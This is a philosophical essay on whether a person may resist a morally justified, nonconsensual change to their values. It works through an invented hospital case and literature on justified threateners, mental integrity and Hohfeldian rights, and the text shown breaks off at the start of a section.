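# May a Person Resist a Justified Change to Their Values?

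## What is a justified interference with a mind, and what counts as resisting it?

Moral philosophers who study self-defence ask when a person may harm someone who threatens them. The victim of an ordinary attacker may use force, within limits. Cases are harder when those who threaten harm have a good reason, such as a bomber crew whose raid will save a hundred civilians and kill five villagers who live nearby. Nearly all of this philosophy concerns killing and injury, but a similar conflict can arise when someone is able to change what another person values and has a strong moral reason to do it. May the person whose values would change resist, and does it matter whether they do so by lying, by blocking the change or by attacking whoever makes it?

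In an invented example, the Signal case, twenty hospital patients have failing brain implants and will die within minutes unless a technician sends the implants a corrective signal. Nora, a visitor, has the same implant, but hers works perfectly, and she cannot get out of range in time. The signal will leave her healthy but permanently erase her central commitments, perhaps her faith or the cause to which she has given thirty years. She will care about other things afterwards. The technician has no other way to save the patients and bears Nora no ill will, and both of them know all these facts. Nora can stop him in three ways: she can lie that the transmitter is faulty and will kill the patients, jam the transmitter, or shoot him. In each case, the twenty patients die.

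Nora faces a value modification, in which someone changes what another person cares about or is committed to without that person's consent. The technician is the interferer and Nora is the resister. The terms that follow come from philosophers who wrote about bombs, trolleys and grenades. Applying these terms to Nora extends the philosophers' arguments from lives to values, and the extension may fail at some points.

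### When the interferer has a justification

"Justified" has a narrower meaning in this debate than in ordinary speech. In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* (2014), Jeff McMahan calls an act permissible if it is not wrong, all things considered. It is justified if it is permissible and there is also a positive moral reason to do it. It is required if the moral reasons for it are decisive, so that omitting it would be wrong. The technician's choice of which finger to press the button with is merely permissible. Pressing the button is justified if saving twenty lives is reason enough. Whether he is also required to press it matters for Nora's case, because frustrating a required act looks worse than frustrating one that the agent was free to skip. McMahan leaves open whether the act in his own main example is required.

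An act may be justified by the facts, by the agent's evidence, or by the agent's beliefs. A technician who had misread the patients' charts would be justified only by his beliefs. McMahan assumes that his agents are justified in all three senses, and the same is true in the Signal case.

A person can be fully justified in acting against somebody's right. In David Rodin's *Justifying Harm* (2011), a man rushes to save an infant teetering at the edge of a precipice, and on the way he knocks down a bystander and bruises his ribs. The man should run, but the bystander still had a right not to be knocked over. McMahan calls such a justified act an infringement of the right, and keeps "violation" for acts against a right that are wrong, all things considered. (Judith Thomson uses "infringement" for every act against a right, and "violation" for the wrongful ones.) Suppose that Nora has a right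 to mental integrity, a proposed right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with one's mind. In McMahan's terms, the technician infringes that right if his reasons are good enough, but would violate it if he sent the same signal to test his equipment.

If the technician's reasons suffice, they give him a lesser-evil justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), people have this justification in mind when they say that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. The good must be substantially greater than the harm, because the person harmed keeps their right. McMahan adds that there must be no other way to avert the greater evil. If the technician could wait two minutes for Nora to leave the building, he would have no such justification for sending the signal now. If he cannot wait, preventing twenty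 deaths may be enough to override her right, but she still has it. One common sign that a right has survived is that the victim seems to have a claim to compensation afterwards, though it is hard to say what would compensate Nora for commitments she no longer holds and so no longer misses.

Liability can ground the same permission in a different way. The encyclopedia's example is an attacker who tries to kill a man out of jealousy. The victim may kill the attacker, although this saves only one life and ends another, because the attacker then has no right not to be killed by him. The attacker has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. Philosophers disagree about whether he forfeits a right he used to have or never had a right that covered such a situation. Either way, to be liable to a harm is to lack a right against that particular harm. Nora is not liable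 to lose her commitments, because all she has done is visit a hospital. If she had sabotaged the twenty implants herself, one could at least argue that she was liable.

McMahan calls someone in the technician's position a justified threatener, a person who acts with moral justification but will infringe the rights of someone who is not liable to the harm. He contrasts this with a just threatener, whose victim is liable to the harm or deserves it. A police sniper who shoots a murderer in the act is a just threatener, and the murderer normally has no right of self-defence against him. Nora has done nothing to lose her right, so we can't conclude on the same grounds that she lacks it.

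Her "right to resist" also needs some care, because the phrase is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) separates two of its meanings, using a scheme from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A has a claim-right that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A has a liberty, which the entry calls a "privilege", to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. Two people can both be at liberty to take the last empty seat in a cinema, while neither has a duty to let the other have it. On the assumption above, Nora has a claim-right that the technician not erase her commitments. That doesn't settle whether she has a liberty to jam his transmitter. Even if she does, he may still be free to unplug her jammer. He would have a duty not to interfere only if she had a claim-right to resist.

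### Two standard cases

Most arguments about justified threateners go back to two examples. In one, McMahan's Tactical Bombers, five airmen are fighting in a just war of humanitarian intervention. If they bomb a certain target, they will save 100 innocent civilians whom enemy soldiers would otherwise kill. There is no other way to save any of the 100. The target lies on the border with a neutral country, and the explosion will unavoidably hurl debris onto a tiny village on the other side, killing all five inhabitants. The crew do not intend these deaths. The villagers have an anti-aircraft weapon and can save themselves by shooting down the plane before it drops the bomb, but this would kill the five airmen and leave the 100 civilians to die.

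McMahan designs the case to exclude other considerations. The villagers are recluses with no ties to one another, so none of them is defending a child or a spouse. The civilians are strangers to the crew. The raid will not kill enemy soldiers or hinder the enemy's war effort, so the only relevant effects are 100 people saved and five killed, a ratio of 20 to one. (The publisher's proof of the chapter prints 17, which McMahan corrected to 20.) He compares this with the five-to-one ratio at which most people would turn the trolley. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the bystander at the switch redirects an existing threat, whereas the bombers create a new one, but he suspects that the better ratio more than makes up for this.

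The other example, Defensive Trolley, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence, which takes it from Helen Frowe's revision of a case by Jonathan Quong. A runaway trolley is heading towards five innocent people. Engineer is about to divert it onto a track where it will kill Workman. Workman can prevent this only by throwing a grenade that will destroy the switch and kill Engineer. If Workman does so, the trolley will hit the five.

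| Case | If nobody resists | If the resister kills the interferer |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical Bombers | 5 villagers die | 5 airmen and 100 civilians die |
| Defensive Trolley | Workman dies | Engineer and the 5 others die |
| Signal | Nora loses her commitments; nobody dies | The technician and the 20 patients die |

Philosophers disagree about what the villagers and Workman may do. The Signal case resembles Tactical Bombers because the technician creates a new threat to Nora and the harm to her is a side effect. (A court that ordered treatment for a violent man's attachment to violence would intend the change, and many philosophers think intended harm is harder to justify.) The ratio is also the same, 20 to one. But McMahan's ratio compares lives with lives, while Nora stands to lose commitments. Without some way of weighing commitments against lives, we can conclude little from the ratio.

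One of McMahan's stipulations is also harder to accept when values rather than lives are at stake. He assumes that the villagers would have no duty to sacrifice their own lives to save the 100 civilians. The Signal case likewise assumes that Nora would have no duty to press the button if she held the transmitter. Some readers will doubt this, since she would survive and twenty other people would be saved. But the case depends on the assumption, because if Nora ought to give up her commitments herself, it is hard to see how she could be free to stop someone else from taking them for the same purpose.

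### Forms of resistance

Forms of resistance differ in how much they do to the interferer, and the mildest is open refusal. Nora can say no, argue, or beg, and none of this wrongs the technician. But it achieves nothing unless he relents, because a lesser-evil justification does not depend on her consent. Refusal is more effective when the interferer needs the resister to cooperate, for instance by attending a clinic or swallowing a pill.

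Concealment and lying come next. A resister might hide from the interferer, or keep quiet about values the interferer has to know in order to change them. Nora's false story about the transmitter goes further, because it deceives the technician about something he is trying to handle well. Henry Sidgwick offers a reason to rank even this below violence. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he found it strange that people might be allowed to kill in defence of themselves and others but not to lie, when a lie would protect them better against a clear invasion of their rights. He argued that a person might lose the right to hear the truth, just as attackers, on the common view, lose their right to personal security while they are trying to injure others. This supports the ranking but doesn't show that Nora may lie, because the technician, unlike Sidgwick's attacker, has a justification for what he does.

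The third form of resistance is blocking the means of interference. McMahan imagines that the villagers have a remote control that can jam the plane's bomb doors. If they use it, the crew fly home unhurt and the 100 civilians die. Nora's jammer works in the same way. The last form is harming the interferer, which ranges from bruising them to shooting them.

The order is most secure at its upper end, where shooting the technician is harder to justify than jamming the transmitter. Non-consequentialist ethics holds, roughly, that outcomes alone do not settle what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among its typical distinctions that causing harm is harder to justify than stopping harm from being prevented. If Nora jams the transmitter, she stops the rescue, but the implants kill the patients. If she shoots the technician, she also causes harm herself. The order of lying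 and blocking is much less secure. A lie manipulates a person's beliefs, while a jammer affects only a machine, so someone who objects to the signal because it bypasses Nora's judgement might well think the lie worse.

Another rule of defensive ethics, the necessity constraint, connects the steps. As usually understood, it requires defenders to use the least harmful means they have of averting a threat, with harm to people who are liable to it counting somewhat less. If Nora can jam the transmitter, she may not shoot the technician, whatever the right view of justified threateners is. That view affects whether she may shoot only if a gun is her only means of defense.

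Twenty patients die whether Nora lies, uses her jammer or uses her gun, so the ranking does not track what happens to them. McMahan points out that the villagers have two reasons not to shoot. Shooting would thwart the rescue, and it would kill people who are not liable to be killed. The jammed bomb doors isolate the first reason. To isolate the second, he imagines that the bomb has already destroyed its target and the debris is in the air. The villagers could then fly the plane by remote control into the debris as a shield, or deflect the debris so that it hits the plane. Kimberly Ferzan, in a review for *Jotwell* (2015), describes a similar device, a shield that throws the debris back and brings down the plane after the bomb has dropped. In each version, saving the civilians kills the airmen.

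Nora's case allows the same variation. Suppose she has a mirror that reflects only the part of the signal aimed at her, so the patients still recover, and the technician also has an implant. The reflected signal will erase his commitments instead of hers, so she would harm the interferer without harming any patient. Now suppose that instead of a mirror she has a metal cap that shields her implant. It is hard to object to her wearing it. But if the technician could have waited for her to put it on, erasing her commitments was never necessary, and he had no lesser-evil justification for doing so. Easy and harmless ways to avoid an interference tend to count against the interference itself.

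### Lesser evil and authority

So far the technician's justification has come from the numbers, and a passing stranger would have it too. Other interferers would appeal to their authority. Suppose a court orders Nora to stand still for the signal. The court claims what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights calls a power, the ability to alter someone's rights and duties. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, the midshipman acquires a duty to scrub it and loses the liberty not to. A legitimate order might likewise remove Nora's liberty to resist, if she has one. A lesser-evil justification gives the technician a moral reason to act, but it does not directly alter Nora's rights or duties. Anyone who thinks it also places a duty on her has to argue for that.

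Powers have limits, however, and a person has an immunity when another party lacks the ability to change their rights and duties. In the entry's example, which is close to Nora's situation, the US Congress cannot, under the Constitution, impose on American citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross. That example concerns an act rather than a change of values. But if people have a moral immunity of this kind over their deepest commitments, the court's order would leave Nora exactly as free to resist as she was before.

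## When can changing someone's values without consent be justified?

The technician can infringe Nora's right to mental integrity only if she has such a right. McMahan could assume that his villagers have a right not to be killed, but a right to mental integrity is newer and more disputed. Even people who accept it disagree about when someone may override it. Some justifications leave the person with a right to defend, while others don't.

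### The right to mental integrity

Much of the discussion starts from *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), by Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. Douglas and Forsberg call the article seminal in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021). Bublitz and Merkel find it strange that cutting someone's hair can be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. They propose a legal right to mental self-determination that would include freedom from severe mental interference by the state or anyone else. Their examples include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, an online store that uses subliminal images, and, close to Nora's case, someone who covertly alters another person's brain activity through an implanted electrode.

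Bublitz and Merkel also think it evident that governments must not use new technology to change people's desires and beliefs, and they infer that people must have a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg think this inference is too hasty. Perhaps governments should stay out of people's minds only because they would usually do more harm than good there. If that were the only reason, Nora would have no right of this kind. Her loss would count against sending the signal, but twenty lives might outweigh it. The right therefore needs its own justification, and Douglas and Forsberg develop three rationales for it.

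One argument for a separate duty not to interfere with other people's minds appeals to intuition. A barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down, so she secretly slips a mild, fast-acting antidepressant into his coffee, and his mood lifts for a few hours. In a second version, he looks wheezy and she slips him an anti-asthma drug. Douglas and Forsberg judge the antidepressant more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way, although both drugs interfere with his body to about the same degree. A separate duty would explain this difference, and also why it is wrong to hypnotise people against their will even though hypnosis does nothing objectionable to their bodies.

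Another argument for a right to mental integrity is consistency with the right to bodily integrity. Philosophers who defend the bodily right usually base it on self-ownership, on a personal sovereignty like a state's over its territory, or on people's interest in running their own lives. All three grounds seem to apply to the mind too. If the self is in the mind and the body is only its container, as some theories hold, they may support mental integrity better than bodily integrity.

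The last rationale is that technology could let someone interfere with a mind without doing anything to the body that the law already forbids. This answers the complaint that the right would be pointless because existing law already covers such interference. Douglas and Forsberg imagine a budding neuroscientist whose housemate has a sore leg after a half-marathon. She creeps into his room and holds magnets just above his scalp, which dulls the pain for days. She has clearly acted wrongly, but because she never touches him, a right to bodily integrity doesn't easily cover what she did.

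Douglas and Forsberg discuss a legal right, and they say they are "not at all convinced" that these rationales justify one in the end. Nora needs a moral right, because she wants to know what she may do whatever the law says. The first two rationales carry over to a moral right fairly easily, since they rest on moral premises. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), Douglas has since written a book defending a moral right against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. The signal infringes this right, whereas a friend who argued Nora out of her faith would not.

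*The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) lists Douglas's criteria for whether an interference is significant: how many mental states it affects, how central they are, and how large and lasting the change is. Nora's loss is significant by any of these measures. But some other definitions might exclude her. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno count something as a threat to mental integrity only if it causes physical or psychological harm, and the signal leaves Nora healthy. *The Right to Personal Integrity* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) rejects this condition. Under it, someone could stimulate a prisoner's brain without his consent to make him more empathetic, and this wouldn't infringe his right to mental integrity as long as it didn't harm him. That result seems wrong in the prisoner's case and worse in Nora's.

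Some critics doubt that the right to mental integrity is needed. In *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) argue that some experts define it so broadly that violations are everywhere, which trivialises the serious ones. They also call it superfluous, because concepts such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights and harm already explain what is wrong in most cases. Aas replies in *In defence of mental integrity*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, that the right is not redundant. He also answers a second objection he finds in their article, that the right would demand too much because people have no general duty not to influence or interpret one another's minds. He compares it with other integrity rights, such as those over bodies, territory and data, where he argues that people must protect a boundary to keep an underlying system integrated. He holds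 that the right is not redundant because the mind's boundary differs from those that define our rights over our bodies, selves or lives. Crossing that boundary without consent is not always a trespass, he argues, so the right need not forbid ordinary influence.

The complaint about breadth has little bearing on Nora, because a definition narrow enough to satisfy Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel would presumably still cover the permanent erasure of someone's deepest commitments. Their charge of redundancy is more interesting. The technician doesn't manipulate Nora, spy on her or exploit a weakness, so the remaining objections mainly concern her autonomy and the harm to her. If her autonomy gives her a claim-right against the signal, that right already protects her and she doesn't need a new one. If the signal is wrong only because it harms her, she again has no right against it, only a harm to be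 weighed against the reasons for using it.

### Four routes to a justification

Even if Nora has a claim-right, there are at least four ways someone might justify changing a person's values without consent.

Forfeiture is the most familiar justification, and ethicists have debated it mainly in the context of criminal offenders. Some jurisdictions give sex offenders drugs that lower testosterone, sometimes as compulsory treatment in the community or as a condition of parole, according to Shaw (2022), in *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights*. Researchers are also studying drugs that might reduce aggression and magnetic stimulation that might increase empathy. The usual assumption was that offenders had to consent to such interventions. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, challenged that assumption. He suggested that a crime might make the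 offender morally liable to certain medical interventions, and argued that an appeal to bodily integrity does not defeat this claim. Barn (2016), in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?*, reads him as arguing from a comparison with prison, which states impose without consent. The argument then depends on the claims that imprisonment is justifiable and that forcing it on someone is not meaningfully different from forcing a medical intervention on them.

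Mental integrity bears on the second of these claims. One might argue that prison confines a person but leaves them to make up their own mind, while the drug changes their desires directly. Shaw notes that Douglas himself called the right to mental integrity the "most promising" basis for an objection. But prison changes minds too, and Shaw cites a study in which prisoners did worse on tests of attention and impulse control after three months in prison than in their first week.

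If Douglas is right about liability, a liable offender has no right against the drug, so giving it to him does not wrong him. But a person is always liable to something in particular, and a drug can have other effects. Drugs that suppress a man's desire to assault children also dampen his desire for his wife, and a future drug against aggression might take away a passion for boxing. Unless his crime also makes him liable to those losses, he keeps a right against them, and whoever imposes the drug has to justify them in some other way. Shaw also mentions that David Birks and Douglas tentatively suggest that interfering with mental states that are bad all things considered may be unobjectionable. On that view, the offender never had a right to his violent desires that he could forfeit.

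A lesser-evil justification doesn't require any wrongdoing by the person whose values are changed. Ligthart and colleagues come closest to this justification, though they write about legal proportionality. Like McMahan, they distinguish infringements from violations. Courts and scholars read the privacy articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as covering mental integrity. Under these articles, a state may infringe the right if it has a basis in law, a legitimate purpose and a proportionate means. More severe infringements need weightier reasons. Ligthart and colleagues argue that direct brain interventions need especially weighty reasons because they leave the person little control over what happens in their mind, and that those reasons must be weightier still if there are harmful side effects. They think that if any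 reason is weighty enough, preventing crimes such as rape and murder is a likely candidate.

Applying this reasoning to the technician extends it, because he isn't a state and because the people in these examples are nearly all offenders. With offenders, it is hard to tell how much of the justification comes from the good the intervention would do and how much from their guilt. Compulsory X-ray screening for tuberculosis, which Ligthart and colleagues list among infringements of the right to bodily integrity, is a clearer case because the people screened have done nothing wrong. If the state may screen them anyway, that is because screening benefits others, and they still have the right it infringes. Nora is in the same position, but she has far more to lose.

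A third possible justification is lawful authority. In human-rights law, a legal basis is only one of the conditions. A statute that prescribed brain stimulation for shoplifters would provide that basis but fail on proportionality. Authority does determine who may act and by what procedure. When the UN Human Rights Committee examined coercive electroconvulsive treatment in Norway, it told Norway to strengthen the safeguards for patients and specify in law when doctors may use the treatment, but did not rule the practice out. Someone subject to a lawful order therefore keeps the right against everyone who lacks the authority, and against officials who exceed theirs. Whether they also acquire a duty to submit depends on how far legitimate authority extends.

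The remaining possible justification is the person's own benefit, which was the barista's reason and the housemate's. A benefit doesn't stop an act from being an infringement. Ligthart and colleagues report that Bublitz explicitly includes coercive treatments and other non-consensual "improvements". Benefit also seems a weak justification when the beneficiary is a competent adult, and weaker still when the change is to that person's values. A surgeon with an unconscious patient can ask what the patient would want, given what the patient cares about. If somebody proposes to replace Nora's faith for her own good, everything she cares about now counts against it, and the values by which she might later approve are the ones the intervention would give her. Benefit is a better reason for offering a change than for imposing one. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?*, for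 example, argues that offenders have a moral right to be offered neurorehabilitation.

How a change is justified matters to whether a person may resist it. Suppose Victor, who sabotaged the twenty implants, is in the hospital with Nora and has an implant himself. The same signal will erase his deepest commitments and hers. Assume that his crime makes him liable to this loss. If Victor jams the transmitter, he lets twenty people die to defend something he has no right to keep. Nora, however, would be preventing the infringement of a right that she still has. That doesn't prove that she may jam it, but an argument against her doing so has to be about the patients or the technician, because she does have something to defend.

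### Does freedom of thought admit exceptions?

On an absolutist view, changing someone's values without consent can never be justified. Human-rights lawyers generally regard freedom of thought as an absolute right, unlike mental integrity under the privacy articles. *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* (Rainey, 2023) quotes the UN Human Rights Committee, which allows no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience. Because a state can't defend an infringement of this freedom as proportionate, every infringement is a violation.

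How much the right to freedom of thought protects depends on what "thought" covers, and Ligthart and colleagues distinguish three readings. The narrow reading, which has little support today, confines the right to religious thought. A moderate reading covers thoughts of great personal importance, including political and philosophical convictions and arguably a person's deepest wishes. The broadest reading covers any mental state with content, however trivial. The European Court of Human Rights seems closest to the moderate reading, since it has said the right protects views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance".

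On the moderate reading, Nora's faith and her thirty-year cause have absolute protection, but most of what reformers want to change in offenders does not. Ligthart and colleagues point out that empathy, impulse control and appetite for risk are not "thoughts" in the ordinary sense, so an intervention that targets them will usually fall under the qualified right, where the state can still argue that its means are proportionate. They accept, however, that the moderate reading might absolutely protect a violent or paedophilic desire if it occupies as large a place in someone's life as a religion does.

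If the absolutist is right and the Signal case falls within the protected area, the technician is an unjustified threatener despite his good intentions. The puzzle about resisting a *justified* change then doesn't arise for Nora. It would arise only for lesser interferences, such as a temporary change of mood.

One objection to absolutism is that most people in this debate think it permissible to kill one person to save enough others, at least as a side effect. If the bomber crew may kill five villagers to save 100 people, it would be surprising if the technician could never erase one woman's faith to save twenty. The absolutist can reply that human-rights law already works this way. It forbids torture without exception while permitting capital punishment, so whether it prohibits an act absolutely doesn't depend only on how bad the outcome is for the victim. This reply is fair, but it works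 best for the acts people usually have in mind when they call freedom of thought absolute, such as indoctrination, re-education camps and forced neurological interventions meant to change opinions. In each of these, someone sets out to control what another person thinks. Governments would also abuse exceptions, which is a good practical reason not to give them any. Neither point is a strong objection to the technician, who isn't trying to control what Nora thinks and would be delighted if her faith survived.

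### Value change as a side effect and as a means

In the Signal case, Nora's loss contributes nothing to the rescue. The patients would still live if her implant did not respond to the signal. In a second case, the patients have a blood disease, and only repeated donations from Nora can save them. Her faith forbids these donations, and she has no duty to make them. The technician uses her implant to erase her faith, and she then volunteers. Twenty people live and Nora loses the same thing as before, but this time the rescue works by changing her values.

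David Birks and Alena Buyx use the familiar distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm to compare brain interventions with imprisonment. As Shaw explains, they suppose that a brain intervention and a minimally decent prison damage an offender's mental integrity equally. They argue that the intervention is still harder to justify in one respect, because those who administer it intend the mental change, whereas prison authorities only foresee it.

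Birks and Buyx go further and argue that a doctor who knows everything a drug does intends all of it. They borrow Philippa Foot's example of cavers who escape by blowing up a companion stuck in the only exit. The cavers can't claim that they meant only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect, because being blown to pieces just is being killed. In the same way, they say, lowering a man's testosterone just is making him less likely to have valuable sexual desires. If this is right, the technician probably intends Nora's loss as well, and my two versions of her story are morally closer than they look.

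Shaw replies that on this account medicines would have no known side effects. A doctor who prescribes an antihistamine for an itch would intend to make the patient drowsy, which few doctors would accept. The drug causes both the relief and the drowsiness, but neither consists in the other, whereas the caver's death does consist in the explosion of his body. That seems right, and it means that the technician in the original case only foresees Nora's loss. But Shaw also doubts that the distinction between intended effects and side effects matters as much here as people assume. She suggests that the two may lie on a spectrum, and that when an agent is virtually certain of an effect, as the technician is certain of Nora's loss, the effect may move towards the intended end.

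Birks and Buyx describe the interest in mental integrity as an interest in not having others *intentionally* alter one's mental states. If the right to mental integrity is defined that way, the original signal may not infringe it. Ligthart and colleagues object that this definition would give people less protection against interventions with serious side effects. The standard cases support their objection. The man in Rodin's example doesn't aim to bruise the bystander, and the bombers don't aim to kill the villagers, but both infringe rights. It would be odd if minds were an exception. The blood donation case is probably harder to justify than the Signal case, but Nora has a right at stake in both.

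### Is the protection only a liberty?

Rainey accepts that mental integrity matters but denies that anyone has a claim-right to it. He argues that it is what Hohfeld called a privilege, or liberty. On his view, Nora does no wrong by keeping her mind as it is, but nobody has a duty to her not to interfere with it. His main argument is that such a duty would have absurd results. A logic teacher would infringe a student's rights by correcting an invalid inference, and someone would infringe a friend's rights by pointing out that the number 9 bus goes to Aldwych, not Shepherd's Bush.

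These examples count against the broadest definitions of the right, but not against Douglas's, because the teacher and the friend both offer reasons, while the technician who sends the signal offers none. Rainey considers a case closer to Nora's, in which an evil hypnotist makes a victim commit a burglary. He dismisses it as unrealistic and adds that one could treat the hypnotism as a physical assault or a form of coercion anyway. Neither answer helps much with Nora's case. It is invented too, but an invented case can still test whether a duty exists. And if the technician's only offence were against her body, a signal that erased her faith would be no worse than one that harmlessly warmed her implant.

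Suppose Rainey is still right. The technician would then need no lesser-evil justification for what he does to Nora's mind, because he would have no duty to her to leave it alone. She could still try to keep her commitments, and he could try to stop her, like the two people heading for the last seat in the cinema. Rainey quotes a parallel about self-defence, in which someone who pins down the victim of an attack wrongs the victim, but only by interfering with their body, which the victim has a claim against anyway. Likewise, the technician would wrong Nora if he held her down to keep her away from the jammer, but perhaps not if he unplugged it.

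A bare liberty would also do little to justify more violent resistance. The technician has a claim-right not to be shot, and Nora could not say that he was about to infringe a right of hers, at least over her mind. She might be free to wear the metal cap, and perhaps to use the jammer if she owes the patients no duty to leave the transmitter alone. Justifying anything more would require the claim-right that Rainey denies her.

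## If an interference is justified, does it follow that resisting it is wrong?

Suppose that Nora does have a claim-right against the signal, and that saving twenty patients justifies the technician in infringing it. Many people will think that if he is justified in sending the signal, she can't also be justified in stopping him.

Steinhoff (2012), in *Rights, Liability, and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, quotes the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who denied that anyone has a right to use force against a just attack, any more than a criminal has a right to fight off arresting officers. But Grotius was writing about people who had given others just cause to attack them, so his comparison fits Victor, who sabotaged the implants, but not Nora.

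### The argument that only one side can be justified

If the technician is justified in sending the signal and Nora is justified in jamming it, then each is morally permitted to defeat the other, which looks close to a contradiction. In *Self-Defense*, Jeremy Waldron (2000) asks whether a justification for killing must hold from a point of view that transcends the killer's own, such as society's or God's, or can be agent-relative. If a justification must hold from an impartial point of view, Nora and the technician can't both have one, because nobody who looks at the hospital impartially could want the signal to go out and also want Nora to stop it. If it can be agent-relative, what Nora stands to lose might justify her resistance without weakening the technician's justification. Waldron considers the answers given by Locke, by the criminal-law scholar Sanford Kadish, and by Hobbes, who left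 condemned men free to resist a sovereign entitled to execute them.

In criminal law, the answer to this question affects whom a passer-by may help. The American legal theorist George Fletcher held that only one party to a violent conflict can be justified and the other can at most have an excuse. Schopp (1998), in *Justification Defenses and the Conventional Public Morality*, sets out the reasoning behind such a view. "Justified" can't just mean "not liable to punishment", because courts don't punish people who have an excuse either. The law should also guide conduct, so it must give a right answer for each situation. If an act is objectively right, the person has a right to do it, so others have a duty not to interfere. Otherwise the law would permit violent conflicts in which both sides were justified.

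The weak step is from "the right thing to do" to "a right to do it". Suppose a woman bids for a painting at auction to give it to a children's hospital. Her bid is permissible and she has a good moral reason to make it, but a collector who wants the painting for his living room may still outbid her without wronging anyone. Given what statutes are for, legislators may have good reason to write them so that only one side of a fight can win in court, but this doesn't show that morality works the same way.

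The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd defends the most developed version of the argument. *Moral Combat* (Moore and Hurd, 2020) restates the correspondence thesis, which Hurd had named in an earlier book of the same title. The thesis is that whether an act is justifiable determines whether it is justifiable to permit or prevent it. Hurd reasons that one act can't be both right and wrong, so one person can't be justified in doing it while another is justified in preventing it.

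Moore and Hurd use the example of two shipwrecked mothers to show what a morality without the thesis would be like. The mothers reach a plank that will hold only one infant. If each has a duty to put her own child on it and keep the other's child off, one mother can do her duty only if the other fails to do hers. Moore and Hurd think such rules would be unfair to the people living under them. They call this kind of conflict moral combat. It is "strong" if both sides have duties, "weak" if both merely have permissions, and "mixed" if one has a duty and the other a permission.

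Hurd's argument needs the further principle that whenever an act is right, preventing it is wrong. Without it, we can call both sending the signal and jamming it permissible, because they are two acts by two people and we don't have to call either one both right and wrong. Consequentialists can defend the principle. If only outcomes matter, and an outcome is equally good or bad whoever brings it about, it can't be right for one person to produce it and right for another to prevent it. But on the most plausible non-consequentialist theories, different people have different reasons, so Moore and Hurd concede that no such argument is available there and appeal to unfairness instead.

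That complaint is strongest when both sides have duties. If Nora is merely permitted to jam the transmitter, she doesn't fail morally by losing. The technician may have a duty to press the button, but it would be strange to accuse him of failing in that duty because she jammed his equipment. Moore and Hurd would still call it a failure, because they hold that our duties are to succeed, not merely to try.

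### Right, or merely permissible?

Whether "he is justified" implies "she must not resist" depends on what "justified" means. McMahan defines an act as justified if it is permissible and there is a positive moral reason to do it, whatever duties other people have. The woman at the auction and the technician are both justified in this sense.

Hurd uses a stronger notion. By "permission" she means what she and Moore call a protected permission, which includes a duty on others not to prevent the act. In Hohfeld's terms, it combines a liberty with a claim-right. If the technician has a protected permission against Nora to send the signal, it follows by definition that she has a duty not to stop him. But the twenty lives at stake show, at most, that he does no wrong by infringing her right. To show that his permission is protected, one would also have to show that Nora has a duty to let him send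 the signal, which is the conclusion the argument was supposed to reach.

Moore and Hurd answer that a permission nobody has a duty to respect, which they call a "naked liberty" (Jeremy Bentham's phrase), is morally empty. Their example is two diners who both want the last dessert at a buffet, and they say it is implausible to treat killing as if it were choosing a dessert. They are right that killing is different, but a liberty is only the absence of a duty, and a duty may be absent because nothing important is at stake or because something very important outweighs it.

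Moore and Hurd's own treatment of the plank is a case of the second kind. Suppose both infants are on it and about to drown, and neither mother will yield. Moore and Hurd conclude that the mothers' obligations then lapse, and that each has a naked liberty to throw the other's child into the sea and to resist the other's attempt to do the same. If naked liberties can cover that, they can cover Nora and her jammer. Moore and Hurd would deny that a naked liberty makes her act *right*, but she does no wrong if she has no duty to refrain.

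If Helen Frowe is right that lesser-evil acts are required, the technician has a duty to send the signal. His duty makes it harder to see how Nora could be free to thwart him, but we would need another argument to show that she has a duty not to.

The distinction between claim-rights and liberties blocks the inference, but it doesn't establish that Nora may resist. Olsthoorn, in *Directed and Nondirected Duties Not to Exercise Rights to Wage Defensive War*, points out that "liberty" is ambiguous. In Hohfeld's sense, Nora has a liberty against the technician if she owes *him* no duty to leave the transmitter alone. In another sense, she has a liberty only if jamming it is permissible, all things considered. She could have the Hohfeldian liberty and still act wrongly, because she owes a duty to the patients or has a duty owed to nobody in particular. Steinhoff likewise says that one person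 can have a liberty against another to kill them, yet not be permitted to do so because of the greater good.

Accepting the correspondence thesis doesn't settle whether Nora must stand still, because the thesis also works in reverse. If it is clear that she may jam the transmitter, then the technician was never justified in sending the signal. The thesis implies that at most one of them is in the right, but not which one. Moore and Hurd's discussion of an innocent aggressor, such as a small child who is about to shoot someone, illustrates this. Both hold that there is no moral combat, but they disagree about whether the victim may kill the child. Hurd thinks the victim may not, though he may have an excuse. Moore thinks he may, because the child's action disturbed the status quo.

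### Two gladiators

A single case in which both sides are justified would disprove the general claim. Such cases are easy to find if "justified" means justified by one's evidence, since two people may each reasonably take the other for a murderer. Moore and Hurd accept this, because their thesis is about what is actually right, not what it is reasonable to believe.

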